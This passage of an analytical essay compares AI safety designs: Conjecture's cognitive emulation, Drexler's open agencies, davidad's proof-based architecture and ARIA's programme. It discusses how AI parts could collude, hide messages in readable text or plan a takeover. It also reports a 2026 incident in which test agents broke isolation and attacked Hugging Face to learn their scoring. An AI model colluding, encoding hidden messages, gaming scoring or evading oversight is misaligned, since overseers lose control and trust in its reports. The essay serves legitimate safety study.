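People also disagree about how much hidden depth is too much. Roger once proposed a limit of 100,000 consecutive operations without readable text. By his estimate, GPT-3 uses about 400 operations per token, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers behind prover-estimator debate, argued that a depth limit must be very low to guarantee anything, and that a limit in the hundreds of layers is a "fake bound". The post on Astra cites an estimate that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If so, doubling the depth would make those tasks about six times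 as long. The estimate is rough, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones, but doubling the depth isn't obviously a small change.

Redwood Research recommends tracking hidden depth alongside direct tests of monitorability, partly because developers can calculate hidden depth before training. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes looking for designs that make models put more of their reasoning into text.

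### Designed calls and trained reasoning

In the iron example, when the design check returns "no", plain software removes the trial, so the summarising call never receives it. An inspector can therefore be sure that the trial's findings didn't shape the summary. A trained agent may write that it will ignore the trial, but the trial usually stays in its context and can still influence what it writes next.

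| | Designed sequence of calls | Trained chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what each piece of text is for | The developer, before the run | The model, during the run |
| What a later step can draw on | Only the text it receives | Earlier text and the network's internal values for it |
| Where to look for a particular decision | At a known step in the log | Anywhere in a long transcript |
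| What the reader learns about motives | Little, if the call writes only yes or no | Sometimes a great deal, without asking |

The last row favours the trained model. The Hugging Face investigators could learn about behaviour that nobody had designed a step to record. A developer can combine the two approaches by letting every isolated call write out its reasoning. Software then enforces the structure, and the written reasoning may reveal a motive.

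Isolating a step controls which words reach it, but those words can still carry hidden meaning. If a scaffold's calls learned to pass on information through tone, as the model did in MONA's loan experiment, the log would be readable but misleading. Radhakrishnan and colleagues avoided this problem because they prompted their model to split questions rather than training it to. They thought such training might recover the lost accuracy, but didn't know how it would affect the trade-off with faithfulness.

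## Cognitive emulation and its end at Conjecture

A readable log doesn't show what happened inside each model call. Ought accepted that gap and tried to keep it small. Conjecture also wanted to understand the inside of each part, and wanted the parts to work through a problem roughly as a person would.

According to Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work*, the company formed in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees. Connor Leahy, its chief executive, had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built open-source language models. Conjecture was a for-profit company in London, and by mid-2023 it had raised about $10 million from venture capitalists. It announced cognitive emulation, or "CoEm", as its main safety proposal in February 2023.

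Conjecture aimed for systems whose limits people could predict. It didn't expect them to share human values, and it assumed a careful user. If the systems worked, people could use them to speed up harder alignment research before anyone deployed an AI with general human-level abilities.

### Good at chess for human reasons

Conjecture wanted the new systems to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A strong human player recognises familiar patterns, picks a few promising moves and thinks through the replies. Neither AlphaZero nor Deep Blue is good at chess for those reasons. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than a human, but nobody fully understands what it learned. Deep Blue, which IBM built in the 1990s, relied on parts that engineers had made by hand, but it searched vastly more positions than any person could.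 Conjecture used the two programs to illustrate the drawback of its approach, since Deep Blue took much more custom human work than AlphaZero and was far weaker.

The proposal depends on a few terms.

Conjecture used the word **Magic** for computation that nobody understands. This includes most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition, such as a chess player's feeling that a move is right. Conjecture expected to need some Magic, but wanted to use it as rarely as possible and record where and why.

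**Logical emulation** copies what a thought process does, while physical emulation would copy the brain itself by simulating its neurons. A simulated brain would still be a black box, and people would trust it only because they trusted the copying. In a logical emulation, a step such as comparing two prices can run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it gives the result a person's reasoning would give and has no hidden side effects, which Conjecture called leaks. The programming language Rust prevents certain memory errors by default and makes programmers mark any code without that protection as "unsafe". Conjecture took Rust as its model and wanted a similar label on every piece of Magic.

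**Bounded capability** means that developers know in advance what a system can't do. GPT-3 lacked this property, since people were still discovering new abilities in it long after its release. Laws and institutions are designed for roughly human abilities, so Conjecture wanted its systems to stay in that range and to fail in ways that people recognise.

The proposal also includes a **swap test**. A developer should be able to replace the people in a scheme with cognitive emulations without breaking the scheme or drastically changing its behaviour. In Ought's question trees, for example, an emulation could take over one of the 15-minute workspaces, and the other workers shouldn't notice much difference. Conjecture thought the test would distinguish real cognitive emulations from "slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

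The swap test is useful, but it doesn't account for the number of copies. An employer who replaces one clerk with an emulation can run ten thousand copies of it the next day. Laws designed around human abilities also depend on human speed and a limited supply of people, so a system could pass the test for each worker it replaces and still fall outside the human range as a whole. Conjecture acknowledged that human thinking probably isn't robust under extreme conditions, but relied on people's long experience of the conditions in which it works acceptably.

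Conjecture also expected that it could point the systems at almost any task. People can put enormous effort into fairly arbitrary goals, as speedrunners do when they try to finish a video game in record time. Conjecture inferred from this that emotions, values and desires are mostly separate from the ability to think, and that developers could largely leave them out. It gave little support for this inference. An assistant without anything like human values might do well at a speedrun but struggle to work out what a vague request means.

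### Four things the design ruled out

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a page from July of that year, turns these ideas into design rules.

| What Conjecture ruled out | What it planned instead |
|---|---|
| Scaling models up without a limit | Libraries of human-level "macros", each automating a piece of work, with efficient models trained for specific purposes |
| Autonomous agents or swarms of them | A larger system, with a person in the loop, that can build a reliable module for any human-level task |
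| Big black boxes | An explicit breakdown of human reasoning, using the most specific module or model that can do each part |
| Unsupervised optimisation of end-to-end policies | Gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, as a way to learn about the world but not to shape a whole system's behaviour |

The last rule addresses Ought's worry that the parts' roles would drift. Moonshot's orchestrator, which learned from results how to direct its subagents, is almost exactly what the list forbids.

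Conjecture accepted that systems built this way would be less powerful than superintelligence, and wrote that this was the point. If the approach worked, the main danger would come from people misusing AI, because developers would always have a clear overview of what it could do. That would be an improvement, but the rules describe properties of a finished system and don't explain how to break down a skill that people can't put into words.

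### One small task as a cognitive program

In December 2024, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, another of Conjecture's founders, described the next steps in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They defined cognitive software as anything you could write on a sheet of paper, hand to an intern and expect them to do reasonably well. Ordinary code can't carry out such instructions, but a program can pass them to a language model.

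Conjecture had built a platform for this called Tactics. A program on it, also called a tactic, could be a single line:

`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

The `$do` command sends the instruction to a language model and stores the reply in a variable. Tactics then put the program online and handled logins, the database and running many calls at once.

The check on a trial's design in the iron example could look something like this. Only the `$do` command comes from Tactics, and the rest is simplified.

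```
sentence = $do("Copy the sentence in this paper that explains
                how people got into each group", paper)

if sentence is not in paper:
    stop and ask a person

verdict = $do("Does this sentence describe random assignment?
               Answer yes, no or unclear", sentence)

if verdict is "unclear":
    stop and ask a person

save sentence and verdict
```

Suppose a paper reports that patients joined the two groups alternately, in the order they arrived. The first call copies that sentence, and ordinary code confirms that it appears in the paper. The second call should answer no, because staff can predict the next patient's group and may steer people accordingly. If the model answers yes, an inspector can see the wrong verdict next to the sentence.

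Leahy and Alfour listed three moments when a person can step in. Before the run, a reviewer can read the program and notice that it relies on one sentence, so it would miss a correction on a later page. During the run, a monitor can pause it. Afterwards, someone can read the trace, which records what each step received and returned.

A developer can also test the second instruction on its own, using a few hundred sentences with known answers. Leahy and Alfour argued that AI developers can't test the parts of a neural network separately, and that improving one result often worsens another without warning. They considered this worse than the situation at Oracle, where, according to a former employee, the database's code is so tangled that every change requires millions of tests, which take days to run.

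Their argument about responsibility is less common in alignment research. If a social network's engineers wrote a line of code that made posts by an ethnic minority less visible, a court could identify the line and who wrote it. When a large neural network has the same effect, the company can blame the algorithm. In the trial check, each instruction has an author, so an organisation could hold someone responsible for a bad one.

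By Conjecture's own standards, though, the program only partly succeeds. It has Magic in exactly two places, both marked with `$do`. Tactics made the connections between these calls readable but let users choose between outside model providers, so each call could run on the sort of big black box that Conjecture wanted to avoid. The program can also fail the swap test. If somebody hid a line in the paper telling readers to answer yes, an intern would find it odd, but a language model might obey it.

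Copying human steps doesn't necessarily give the best answers either. On Ought's placebo question, the method modelled on the developers' reasoning helped far less than asking about every paragraph separately, which few people would have the patience to do. Conjecture could reply that it wanted predictable systems more than accurate ones, but customers who need the right answer may disagree.

### The five phases

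Tactics was the start of a five-phase plan.

| Phase | Aim | Progress by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Let people write and run AI programs without managing servers | Tactics was open to users |
| 2. Language design | Create a programming language with model calls built in | An early version, CTAC, was available to try |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | Combine many components and keep them understandable | Conjecture had some internal debugging tools |
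| 4. Vertical scaling | Teach a model new things while tracking what it learns | Internal research on fine-tuning; the full version cost too much |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that think as people do | Conjecture reported a fair amount of work but gave no details |

Leahy and Alfour said they began with infrastructure because, in almost two years of research, poor tools had slowed them down more than a lack of ideas had. Whenever they built something useful, such as a writing assistant or an internal search engine, they lost time on database connections and logins.

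CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics, was inspired by Ltac, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Ltac has a "try" command that attempts a step and, if it fails, restores the proof to its earlier state. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for AI programs. "Reflect" would have a system examine the record of its recent steps and write comments on them, and "reify" would turn such a record into a reusable program. They also wanted the language to track uncertainty and to pause a run that seemed to be going wrong until a person had looked at it. Leahy and Alfour called CTAC an early proof of concept, far from complete. Restoring an earlier state also works only inside the program and can't undo outside actions, such as sending an email.

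The third phase aimed to keep a growing collection of programs under control. Leahy and Alfour's example was Voyager, the Minecraft player that wrote scripts for itself. Some were sensible general tools, such as one for crafting a chest. Others had names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2", with the number five built into what should have been a general skill. A person can read any of these scripts, but a library with separate versions for five pieces of coal and for six soon becomes too big to check. Leahy and Alfour called avoiding such clutter the key problem of this phase. They suggested better type systems, which catch certain errors before a program runs, along with measures of complexity and tools for replaying a run. They had developed some debugging tools in-house but didn't consider them ready for release.

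The fourth phase was the most direct attempt to reduce Magic inside a model. An ordinary language model picks up facts and habits from a huge pile of text, and nobody knows exactly which. Leahy and Alfour imagined an *empty language model*:

1. Train the model on patterns, without facts.
2. Add one selected piece of knowledge.
3. Check whether the model has absorbed it, and what else the model now does differently.
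4. Undo the addition if it had unwanted effects. Otherwise, add the next piece.

They called the resulting record *cognitive provenance*, because it would include both the data and what a model had concluded from it. Such a model would also strengthen the case for short calls by limiting what the network knows before it receives any input. A developer could teach the trial-checking model what it needs to know about study design but little about how to influence people.

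It's unclear how far anyone can separate patterns from facts. For example, a model that has learned how people use the word "doctor" has also learned something about doctors. Leahy and Alfour called the research highly speculative, though they reported significant progress and thought they knew how to complete it. A true empty model was too expensive, so they were working on the smaller problem of *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further. They wanted to teach a model a set of facts or instructions, predict how it would generalise from them, and prevent side effects such as learning human psychology from programmers' comments.

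The final phase was cognitive emulation itself. Mathematicians mostly pass on their tricks for finding proofs by word of mouth, and one milestone would be to capture these tricks in a form that programs could reuse. Teaching a system step by step would also force the experts to understand their own methods. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had much more to say about what human cognition is and how to achieve it, but left that for later.

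### Objections and replies

Readers of the 2023 proposal wanted to know what Conjecture would do. One commenter called it a list of desired properties rather than a research agenda, because it lacked a "how". Another guessed that it meant studying parts of language models until they contained less and less Magic, but noted that the only such result they had studied in depth was a clear match only for models far simpler than a real language model. Conjecture had said from the start that it would withhold most technical details, because it thought other developers were racing to build AI as powerful as possible. The reason was coherent, but the secrecy left outsiders unable to judge the idea. The roadmap, published 21 months later, gave much more detail about programming tools but still almost none about how to emulate human thought.

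Commenters also asked whether the systems could compete with end-to-end training. One asked whether, if they couldn't, Conjecture planned to persuade lawmakers to ban everything else. Another thought Conjecture was years too late to build competitive general AI from scratch. Someone replied that a competitor using a different technology had started nearly seven years after the first project to sequence the human genome, and both finished at about the same time. The comparison works only if the newcomer has the faster technology, and Conjecture had described its own path as slower.

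Leahy and Alfour answered partly on economic grounds. They argued that the economy runs on human thinking, so systems that think like people would be valuable, and institutions would already know how to handle them. This is a good argument that such systems would have customers, but it doesn't explain why those customers would choose them over a cheaper or more capable trained agent. OpenAI had released o1 three months before the roadmap appeared.

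The rest of their answer was political. Leahy and Alfour wrote that the whole roadmap assumed people would make "the sensible choice" not to go straight for superintelligence, and referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a set of policy proposals. They also rejected the idea that market incentives had made harmful AI inevitable, and pointed to companies that pay lobbyists to fight regulation. On this view, governments have to deal with developers' preference for capability that nobody understands, because better engineering can't settle it. One critic replied that somebody else would get to general AI first while Leahy tried to build a perfect version. The critic hadn't heard of any plan for a pause that addressed the difficulty of enforcing it internationally, and wanted Conjecture to work on making ordinary language-model systems follow instructions.

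If governments had restricted end-to-end systems, Conjecture's systems would only have needed to be good enough to use, even if they performed worse. Without such restrictions, the safety argument depends fully on its fourth premise, that Conjecture's systems could compete with end-to-end ones, and the roadmap offers little evidence for it.

Another complaint was that other researchers couldn't reuse much of the work. A commenter argued that a small organisation contributes most through components that others can add to their own systems, as Conjecture had done with its earlier work on interpreting models, whereas cognitive emulation would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another commenter defended the gamble because nobody knows how to solve alignment, so a very different proposal that isn't obviously bad deserves credit. Both points seem right, but creating a new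 programming language made the gamble riskier, because other developers had to adopt Conjecture's tools to use its ideas. Leahy and Alfour had considered building a library for an existing language, but decided against it because they would have inherited that language's accumulated problems and couldn't have changed its internal workings.

One commenter also questioned the claim that people have a lot of experience building safe systems out of humans, pointing out that AI companies consist of humans and still race each other. Another reader answered that food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times, so institutions can improve, but wasn't sure this helped Conjecture's case. I think the objection is fairly strong, because AI development could move much faster than the reforms that made food safer.

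The order of the phases was also a problem. A developer could complete the first three with any language model and end up with a well-organised scaffold, which other companies were also building. Cognitive emulation's distinctive parts, understanding what a model has learned and reproducing human reasoning, came in the last two phases. Leahy and Alfour noted that the phases overlapped in practice and that work on the last two had begun. But these two were the most likely to remain unfinished if the company ran out of time or money.

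### The closure

Leahy said in a March 2026 retrospective that Conjecture was winding down. He became US Director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. He had previously advised the organisation and, in 2023, worked with it to argue for a pause on developing general AI.

Several weaknesses were already clear in the roadmap 15 months earlier. The central technical ideas were at an early stage, the empty language model cost more than Conjecture could afford, and the strategy needed governments to hold back other developers. Any of these could have contributed to the project's end. Leahy's next job suggests that he saw more promise in working on the political problem directly, but it doesn't show that politics played a larger part in ending the project than money or technical difficulties.

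The closure also doesn't show whether cognitive emulation would have been safe. Conjecture doesn't appear to have published a system that met its own definition, so nobody outside the company could run the swap test on one or compare its performance with a trained agent's.

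## Separating planning, judging and acting in open agencies

Conjecture wanted people to understand what happened inside each part of a system. Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, was willing to use parts that nobody understood, including very capable ones. His open agency model relies on dividing the work so that no single part can plan an action, approve it and carry it out.

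Drexler contrasted an open agency with a *unitary agent*, a single system that has its own goals and that makes and carries out plans people may be unable to read. Most discussion of AI risk had assumed a unitary agent powerful enough to dominate everyone else. But when Drexler wrote in early 2023, the most capable systems were language models, which he saw as generators of text without goals of their own. A user can ask such a model for ten plans and discard nine.

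### One factory, five roles

The model is meant for large jobs that need several skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler had no objection to a unitary agent for driving a car or playing a board game. Suppose a company wants to build a factory for iron tablets, with £40 million and three years to do it:

1. *Propose.* The company gives several different models the goal, the budget and perhaps some sketches of similar factories. Each model writes a few plans.
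2. *Criticise.* Other models compare the plans. One checks the costs, another looks for likely accidents, and a third tries to work out how somebody could abuse the plan.
3. *Choose.* The managers read the criticism and pick a plan, or ask for more.
4. *Act.* Separate systems carry out small steps, each with its own deadline and budget. One orders the steel and another schedules the electricians.
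5. *Monitor.* Further systems compare deliveries with orders and the building with the plan. If the foundations cost twice the estimate, the managers ask for a revised plan.

The third step is partly an interpretation, because Drexler wrote that critics "help select" proposals and that people keep directing the work, but did not say how often a person would have to decide. One reader assumed that people would approve every decision and thought this would be slow. Another expected software to check most plans against people's stated preferences. That reader thought the agency could then run in real time, but might need 10 to 20 times as much hardware as a single model.

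The planner in an open agency has to write plans that other systems can interpret, because those systems carry them out. Drexler thought people could usually interpret the plans too, and he suggested rejecting any that came with a poor explanation. A trained agent can also write a plan, but because the same system then acts, it can do something other than what it wrote. A planner in an open agency could still hide a message to the other systems in a readable plan, much as the model in MONA's loan experiment hid an applicant's nationality in its tone.

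### What one bad part can do

Suppose one of the planning models has acquired a goal of its own, and its plan includes a remote connection through which it could later take over the factory's machines. The takeover can succeed only if the managers choose that plan over all the others, every critic misses the connection, the installer follows the instruction, and the monitors overlook the result. These checks don't require the company to know beforehand which part is bad. Drexler argued that this separation makes imperfect alignment methods more useful, because a single failure does less damage.

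However, this works only if the parts don't all fail together. Say the company uses four critics, and each misses 30% of harmful plans. The chance that all four miss the same plan depends on how similar they are:

| Relationship between the critics | Chance that all four miss a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| Their mistakes are independent | 0.8% |
| They share a blind spot that covers one harmful plan in ten, and are otherwise independent | 10.2% |
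| They are copies that make identical mistakes | 30% |
| They cooperate with the planner | 100% |

In the second case, even a thousand critics would miss at least 10% of harmful plans. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models erred on largely different steps, which is a good reason to use critics from several developers. Those critics might still share some blind spots, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

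One reader of Drexler's post also pointed out that the system learns little about what people want when they choose between plans. Picking one plan out of eight conveys three bits of information. Picking the best of four billion, if someone could read that many, would convey only 32 bits, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes. The reader suggested showing people two plans at a time and using each answer to improve the next pair. Showing four billion plans this way would yield two billion bits.

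The calculation is right, and it means the planning models must already be good at producing what people want. But weak selection leaves less room for reward hacking, as in Stuhlmüller and Byun's example of the company adviser.

### Would the parts collude?

Drexler had addressed collusion between the parts in a 2022 post. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* summarises his argument that collusion becomes harder as the participants differ more in knowledge, abilities and situation, and as their roles set them against each other. Adding participants can make it harder still. Developers have practical reasons to build systems this way anyway, because specialists and critics are useful.

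Suppose a plot stays hidden only if all 20 parts of a system keep silent about it, and each part has a 90% chance of doing so. If the parts decide independently, the plot stays hidden about 12% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same decision, it stays hidden 90% of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, gave what he called the standard argument against this. If 20 systems far smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, people shouldn't be confident that they have found an arrangement that prevents the systems from doing so. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach required something like a theorem. He also objected to treating the systems as 20 minds, because a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without being a mind that pursues its own interests.

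Giving the parts different goals isn't enough to stop them cooperating. In an example from the same discussion, systems A and B each want control of the factory. They can cooperate against the managers and then toss a coin for control, or A can report B, in which case the managers keep control.

| How A values the outcomes | A gets control | B gets control | Managers keep control | Value to A of cooperating |
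|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's and B's goals are exact opposites | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 |
| A's and B's goals are merely different | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

A gains nothing from the plot only if its goals are exactly opposed to B's, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could train models precisely enough to arrange that. The alternative is to give A an incentive to report B. If the plot is certain to work, the incentive must be worth more than 0.5 to A. If the plot has only a 12% chance of working because it needs 20 silent participants, an incentive worth more than 0.06 is enough. One of Drexler's readers thought the threat of replacement would be sufficient, since people would stop using any model they caught deceiving them. But that threat deters only models that care about staying in use and are likely to be caught.

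The researcher davidad found Drexler's argument convincing for large groups of systems with a careful design. But for two systems in an unrestricted contest, such as debate, he agreed with Yudkowsky and thought collusion would become almost certain as the systems grew more capable.

Yudkowsky's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that systems that watch each other for deception have to be good at reasoning about minds and deception. He thought it would be less dangerous, though still very dangerous, to build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds at all. In the factory example, the critic that looks for ways to abuse a plan has to be an expert in how factories can be abused.

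He accepted that people might be able to stop weaker systems from cooperating, but asked what good those systems would do if somebody built a stronger one six months later. Drexler answered that they could help people design, test and build strong defences first, so that a later hostile system could seize little. Another participant agreed that such systems could be powerful enough, but doubted that careful researchers could build them before less careful ones built something more integrated.

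### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them had joined the attack, and METR thought their main motive was to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

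The isolation failed, which is a problem for any design that depends on it. A developer of an open agency can't assume that the planner and its critics have no way to communicate just because nobody built one.

The attack is weaker evidence about collusion, because the agents differed from an open agency in almost every way that Drexler considered important:

| | Agents in the test | Open agency |
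|---|---|---|
| Models | Copies of one model | Different models |
| Roles | The same kind of task for all of them | Planning, criticism, action and monitoring |
| Interests | All of them could benefit from learning how the scoring worked | A critic does its job by finding faults in a planner's work |

Copies of one model have little need to bargain because they tend to reason alike. If one concludes that an attack is worthwhile, many others probably will too. Roughly 500 agents stayed out of the attack, but Drexler's argument depends on some parts exposing the others, and staying out doesn't alert anybody.

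The attack is good evidence against relying on many copies of one model to restrain each other, though it doesn't settle whether different models in opposed roles would do better. But developers often use copies because it is simpler than combining models from several companies. Moonshot's subagents, for example, were all copies of one earlier model.

### Competing for budget and approval

An open agency could also go wrong without any plot. One of Drexler's readers expected the parts to face strong pressure to get bigger budgets, even if each was mostly aligned. In the factory, a planner that underestimates costs is more likely to win approval, and the system that orders steel may do its job more easily if it has more money than it needs. Another reader said that corporations, for example, can do harm even when they consist of good people.

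A third reader replied that models would face strong pressure not to deceive, because every deception leaves a record, and people who later found it would stop using the model responsible.

Which pressure is stronger depends on what happens after each choice. Choosing a plan once doesn't change any model's weights, but if the company keeps using the planners whose plans win, or trains new ones on winning plans, it will gradually end up with planners that are good at winning approval. The record helps only with faults that somebody eventually notices. A low estimate of costs is easy to check once the bills arrive, but a hidden weakness in the control system may never be found. The company could reduce the problem by rewarding accurate estimates and using a separate system to set budgets, but this system would also need supervision.

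Drexler thought an agency's goals would be easy to change because people supply them as prompts. The reader who mentioned corporations doubted this too, since organisations can be very hard to redirect even when every member is replaceable. The reader also thought Drexler was unfair to unitary agents, which can also have budgets and write down their plans. That's true, but a budget is more effective if the system that spends the money can't approve an increase.

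### Proof instead of critics

davidad's Open Agency Architecture, published in December 2022, shares part of its name with Drexler's model but depends on a different safeguard. Drexler wanted many fallible systems to check each other. davidad wanted a mathematical proof that a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, stays within agreed limits.

If the task were to control an electricity grid, the procedure would be roughly this:

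1. *Model the world.* AI services turn existing science about the grid into a formal model, and people review each part as programmers review code. Some services look for events that the model allows but that would astonish an engineer.
2. *Specify what is acceptable.* Other services help the people affected to state limits, such as a maximum chance of a blackout. They also look for outcomes that satisfy these limits but that people would still hate.
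3. *Find a policy.* Reinforcement learning searches for policies that work well in the model, while a simulator looks for cases in which they fail.
4. *Prove that it is safe.* A checker confirms that the policy stays within the limits.
5. *Decide.* Another program proposes a compromise between the groups affected, and their representatives vote on whether to use it.
6. *Act.* The policy runs for a limited period and gives tasks that need quick reactions to narrower policies.

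Since nobody knows exactly how the grid behaves, davidad proposed using a whole set of models, M, that should contain something close to the truth. The policy has to meet the limit in all of them:

P(blackout | policy, m) ≤ 0.1% for every model m in M

Suppose engineers are unsure how strong the main power line is, and have two policies to choose from:

| Model | Chance of a blackout with policy A | Chance of a blackout with policy B |
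|---|---|---|
| The line is as strong as the records suggest | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| The line is slightly weaker | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| The line is much weaker | 5% | 0.08% |

If the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the line is much weaker, policy A's average risk is about 0.06%, below the limit. But A still fails the test because it exceeds the limit in one of the three models, while B passes in all of them.

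The main advantage of a proof is that people don't have to trust whoever found it. A powerful AI can search for the policy and its proof, and a small program that people understand can check the proof. In davidad's design, a cleverer AI can shorten the search but can't make a false proof pass. This also leaves the AI systems little opportunity to collude through the search.

However, the proof applies only to the models in M. If a blackout could also start in a way that all the models omit, the policy could pass the test and still cause one. davidad once thought this gap between a model and the world was fatal to such proposals, but came to believe that good enough models were possible. He also expected that if one of the plan's assumptions was wrong, people would find out before deployment, making the plan "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems right if people can't build the model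 or find the proof, but less convincing if they finish a model without noticing that it leaves something out.

A commenter who had tried to summarise the plan noticed that the system searching for a policy is also, in effect, searching for weaknesses in the theorem. If a harmful policy satisfies the theorem as worded, a strong enough search may find it. davidad's services for finding surprising events and unwanted outcomes address this, but they would have to be as thorough as the search itself.

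davidad didn't expect separating the parts to cost much performance. His example was MuZero, whose separate networks he thought could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go. Ought had used the same system as a warning, and davidad agreed that his own requirement, a world model that people understand, was more speculative.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an objection to Drexler's approach that also applies to davidad's. He argued that either the separate services lack what makes intelligence powerful, and so can't do anything important, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

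davidad accepted the second possibility. In his architecture, the powerful part is the one that searches for a policy, and the specification and the proof are supposed to keep it pointed at the right objective. He also accepted that he was avoiding the central problem, if that meant building an AI to which humanity could happily defer forever. He regarded his plan as a compromise for a situation in which advanced AI might arrive before anyone solved that problem.

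One commenter replied that the central problem comes earlier. To do anything impressive in the world, a system has to acquire understanding that people lack, and the difficulty is letting it do this without it killing them. The commenter worried that proposals of this kind just move the dangerous ability from one component to another. davidad answered that the modelling step would mostly organise science that people already have, and that the new ideas would be in engineering, which falls under the planning step, where the proof applies.

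A commenter defending Drexler said Soares had confused two of Drexler's arguments, because the argument about collusion doesn't require weak systems. Drexler's model allows for a planner that would be dangerous by itself and relies on the other parts to contain it. Containment depends on the critics finding the flaws in the planner's plans. The obfuscated arguments in Barnes and Christiano's debates are a reason to doubt that they can, since a clever planner might produce a plan with a flaw that neither it nor any critic can locate.

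davidad has the better answer to Soares where people can write down an accurate model and a complete specification. A power line may be simple enough for that. A plan that depends on how millions of people will react is much harder to formalise, and many of the decisions that people would most like help with are of this kind.

### From gatekeepers to verified software

davidad, whose full name is David Dalrymple, took these ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim as building a "gatekeeper" AI, which would understand the risks of other AI agents and keep them within agreed limits. The first applications were to be tasks such as balancing an electricity grid or improving clinical trials.

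The programme has a budget of £59 million. It began in mid-2024 with three parts: mathematical tools for models and proofs, machine learning to produce AI that could use the tools, and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) lists nine teams in the applications part in April 2025, two led from Oxford. A start-up called HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those supply chains.

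ARIA then changed the plan several times:

| When | Change | ARIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Announced that it had cancelled the main machine-learning project, worth £18 million | General AI models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway |
| Early 2026 | Dropped the planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity | High-risk AI had become openly available, and cybersecurity had the most urgent need for reliable tools |
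| May 2026 | Moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and gave up trying to build agreement on gatekeepers | Timely international agreement had become less likely |
| September 2026 | Opened a rolling call for security software with machine-checked proofs | AI might make proofs practical for software that was previously too large or complicated |

The machine-learning project was due to run from early 2026 until the end of 2027, according to ARIA (2025). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says he had come to expect that no applicant would be worth funding. He told colleagues this shortly before applications closed, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once. General trained agents therefore displaced the programme's machine-learning strand, much as they had displaced hand-built scaffolds.

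ARIA had hoped to use the physical applications to demonstrate an alternative to the general-purpose chat interface, through which people could use powerful AI for specific tasks with a safety guarantee. This alternative would have been most useful if developers had kept their riskiest models from the public. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that progress in AI had disproved that assumption. ARIA therefore dropped the physical applications, but let existing projects finish their first phase.

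davidad also moved from running the programme to advising it, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on it from the start, became its director. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, sets the goal of making society more resilient. AI agents now write software far faster than people can check it, and she wants them to produce proofs along with the code. She planned for the programme to end in late 2027.

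davidad's example is a firewall that protects connections between power stations or water systems over the internet. An AI writes the firewall and a proof that it blocks every message from an unlisted address. A small, trusted program then checks the proof. An AI that only has to pass tests may write code that cheats on them, but a valid proof covers every possible message. davidad argued that this makes the checker's feedback much harder to exploit in training.

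The firewall could still fail if the specification is incomplete, for instance if an attacker takes control of a machine on the list. Ammann expects people's main job to become checking the specification and its assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. She leaves open how much people can rely on the AI systems that do the work, and asks whether those systems will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

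ARIA's September 2026 call asks teams to work in eight-week cycles, with outside testers attacking each system the teams verify. By early December ARIA was putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

This is much less ambitious than the 2022 architecture, which was supposed to limit everything a powerful AI did. A proof about a firewall covers only the firewall, not what the AI that wrote it does elsewhere. But the newer work still separates the untrusted system that searches for an answer from the simple program that checks it. This separation works with any kind of AI, including agents trained end to end, and becomes more useful as AIs get better at writing proofs.

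## Comprehensive AI services: the predictions scored

The open agency model grew out of a wider forecast of AI development. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler predicted that general ability would come from a growing collection of AI services, each doing some kind of task for a client. He called this *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS) and contrasted it with the usual picture of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a single agent that can learn any task, pursues its own goals and redesigns itself to become more capable.

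In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS corresponds to "general" in AGI. He avoided the term AGI because people who use it tend to mean an agent. CAIS also includes many agents, but they are products that some of the services build.

### How services add up to general ability

Drexler's standard example is a translation service. It may need deep knowledge of chemistry and psychology, because people write about both, but it takes in one text, returns another and stops. Drexler argued that training the service for quality and speed would concentrate its computing on translation, however broad its knowledge.

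A collection of such services becomes general if some of them can build new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software that warns doctors about patients with too much iron in their blood:

1. One service turns the request into a specification and asks the hospital about anything unclear.
2. Another looks for an existing service that does something similar.
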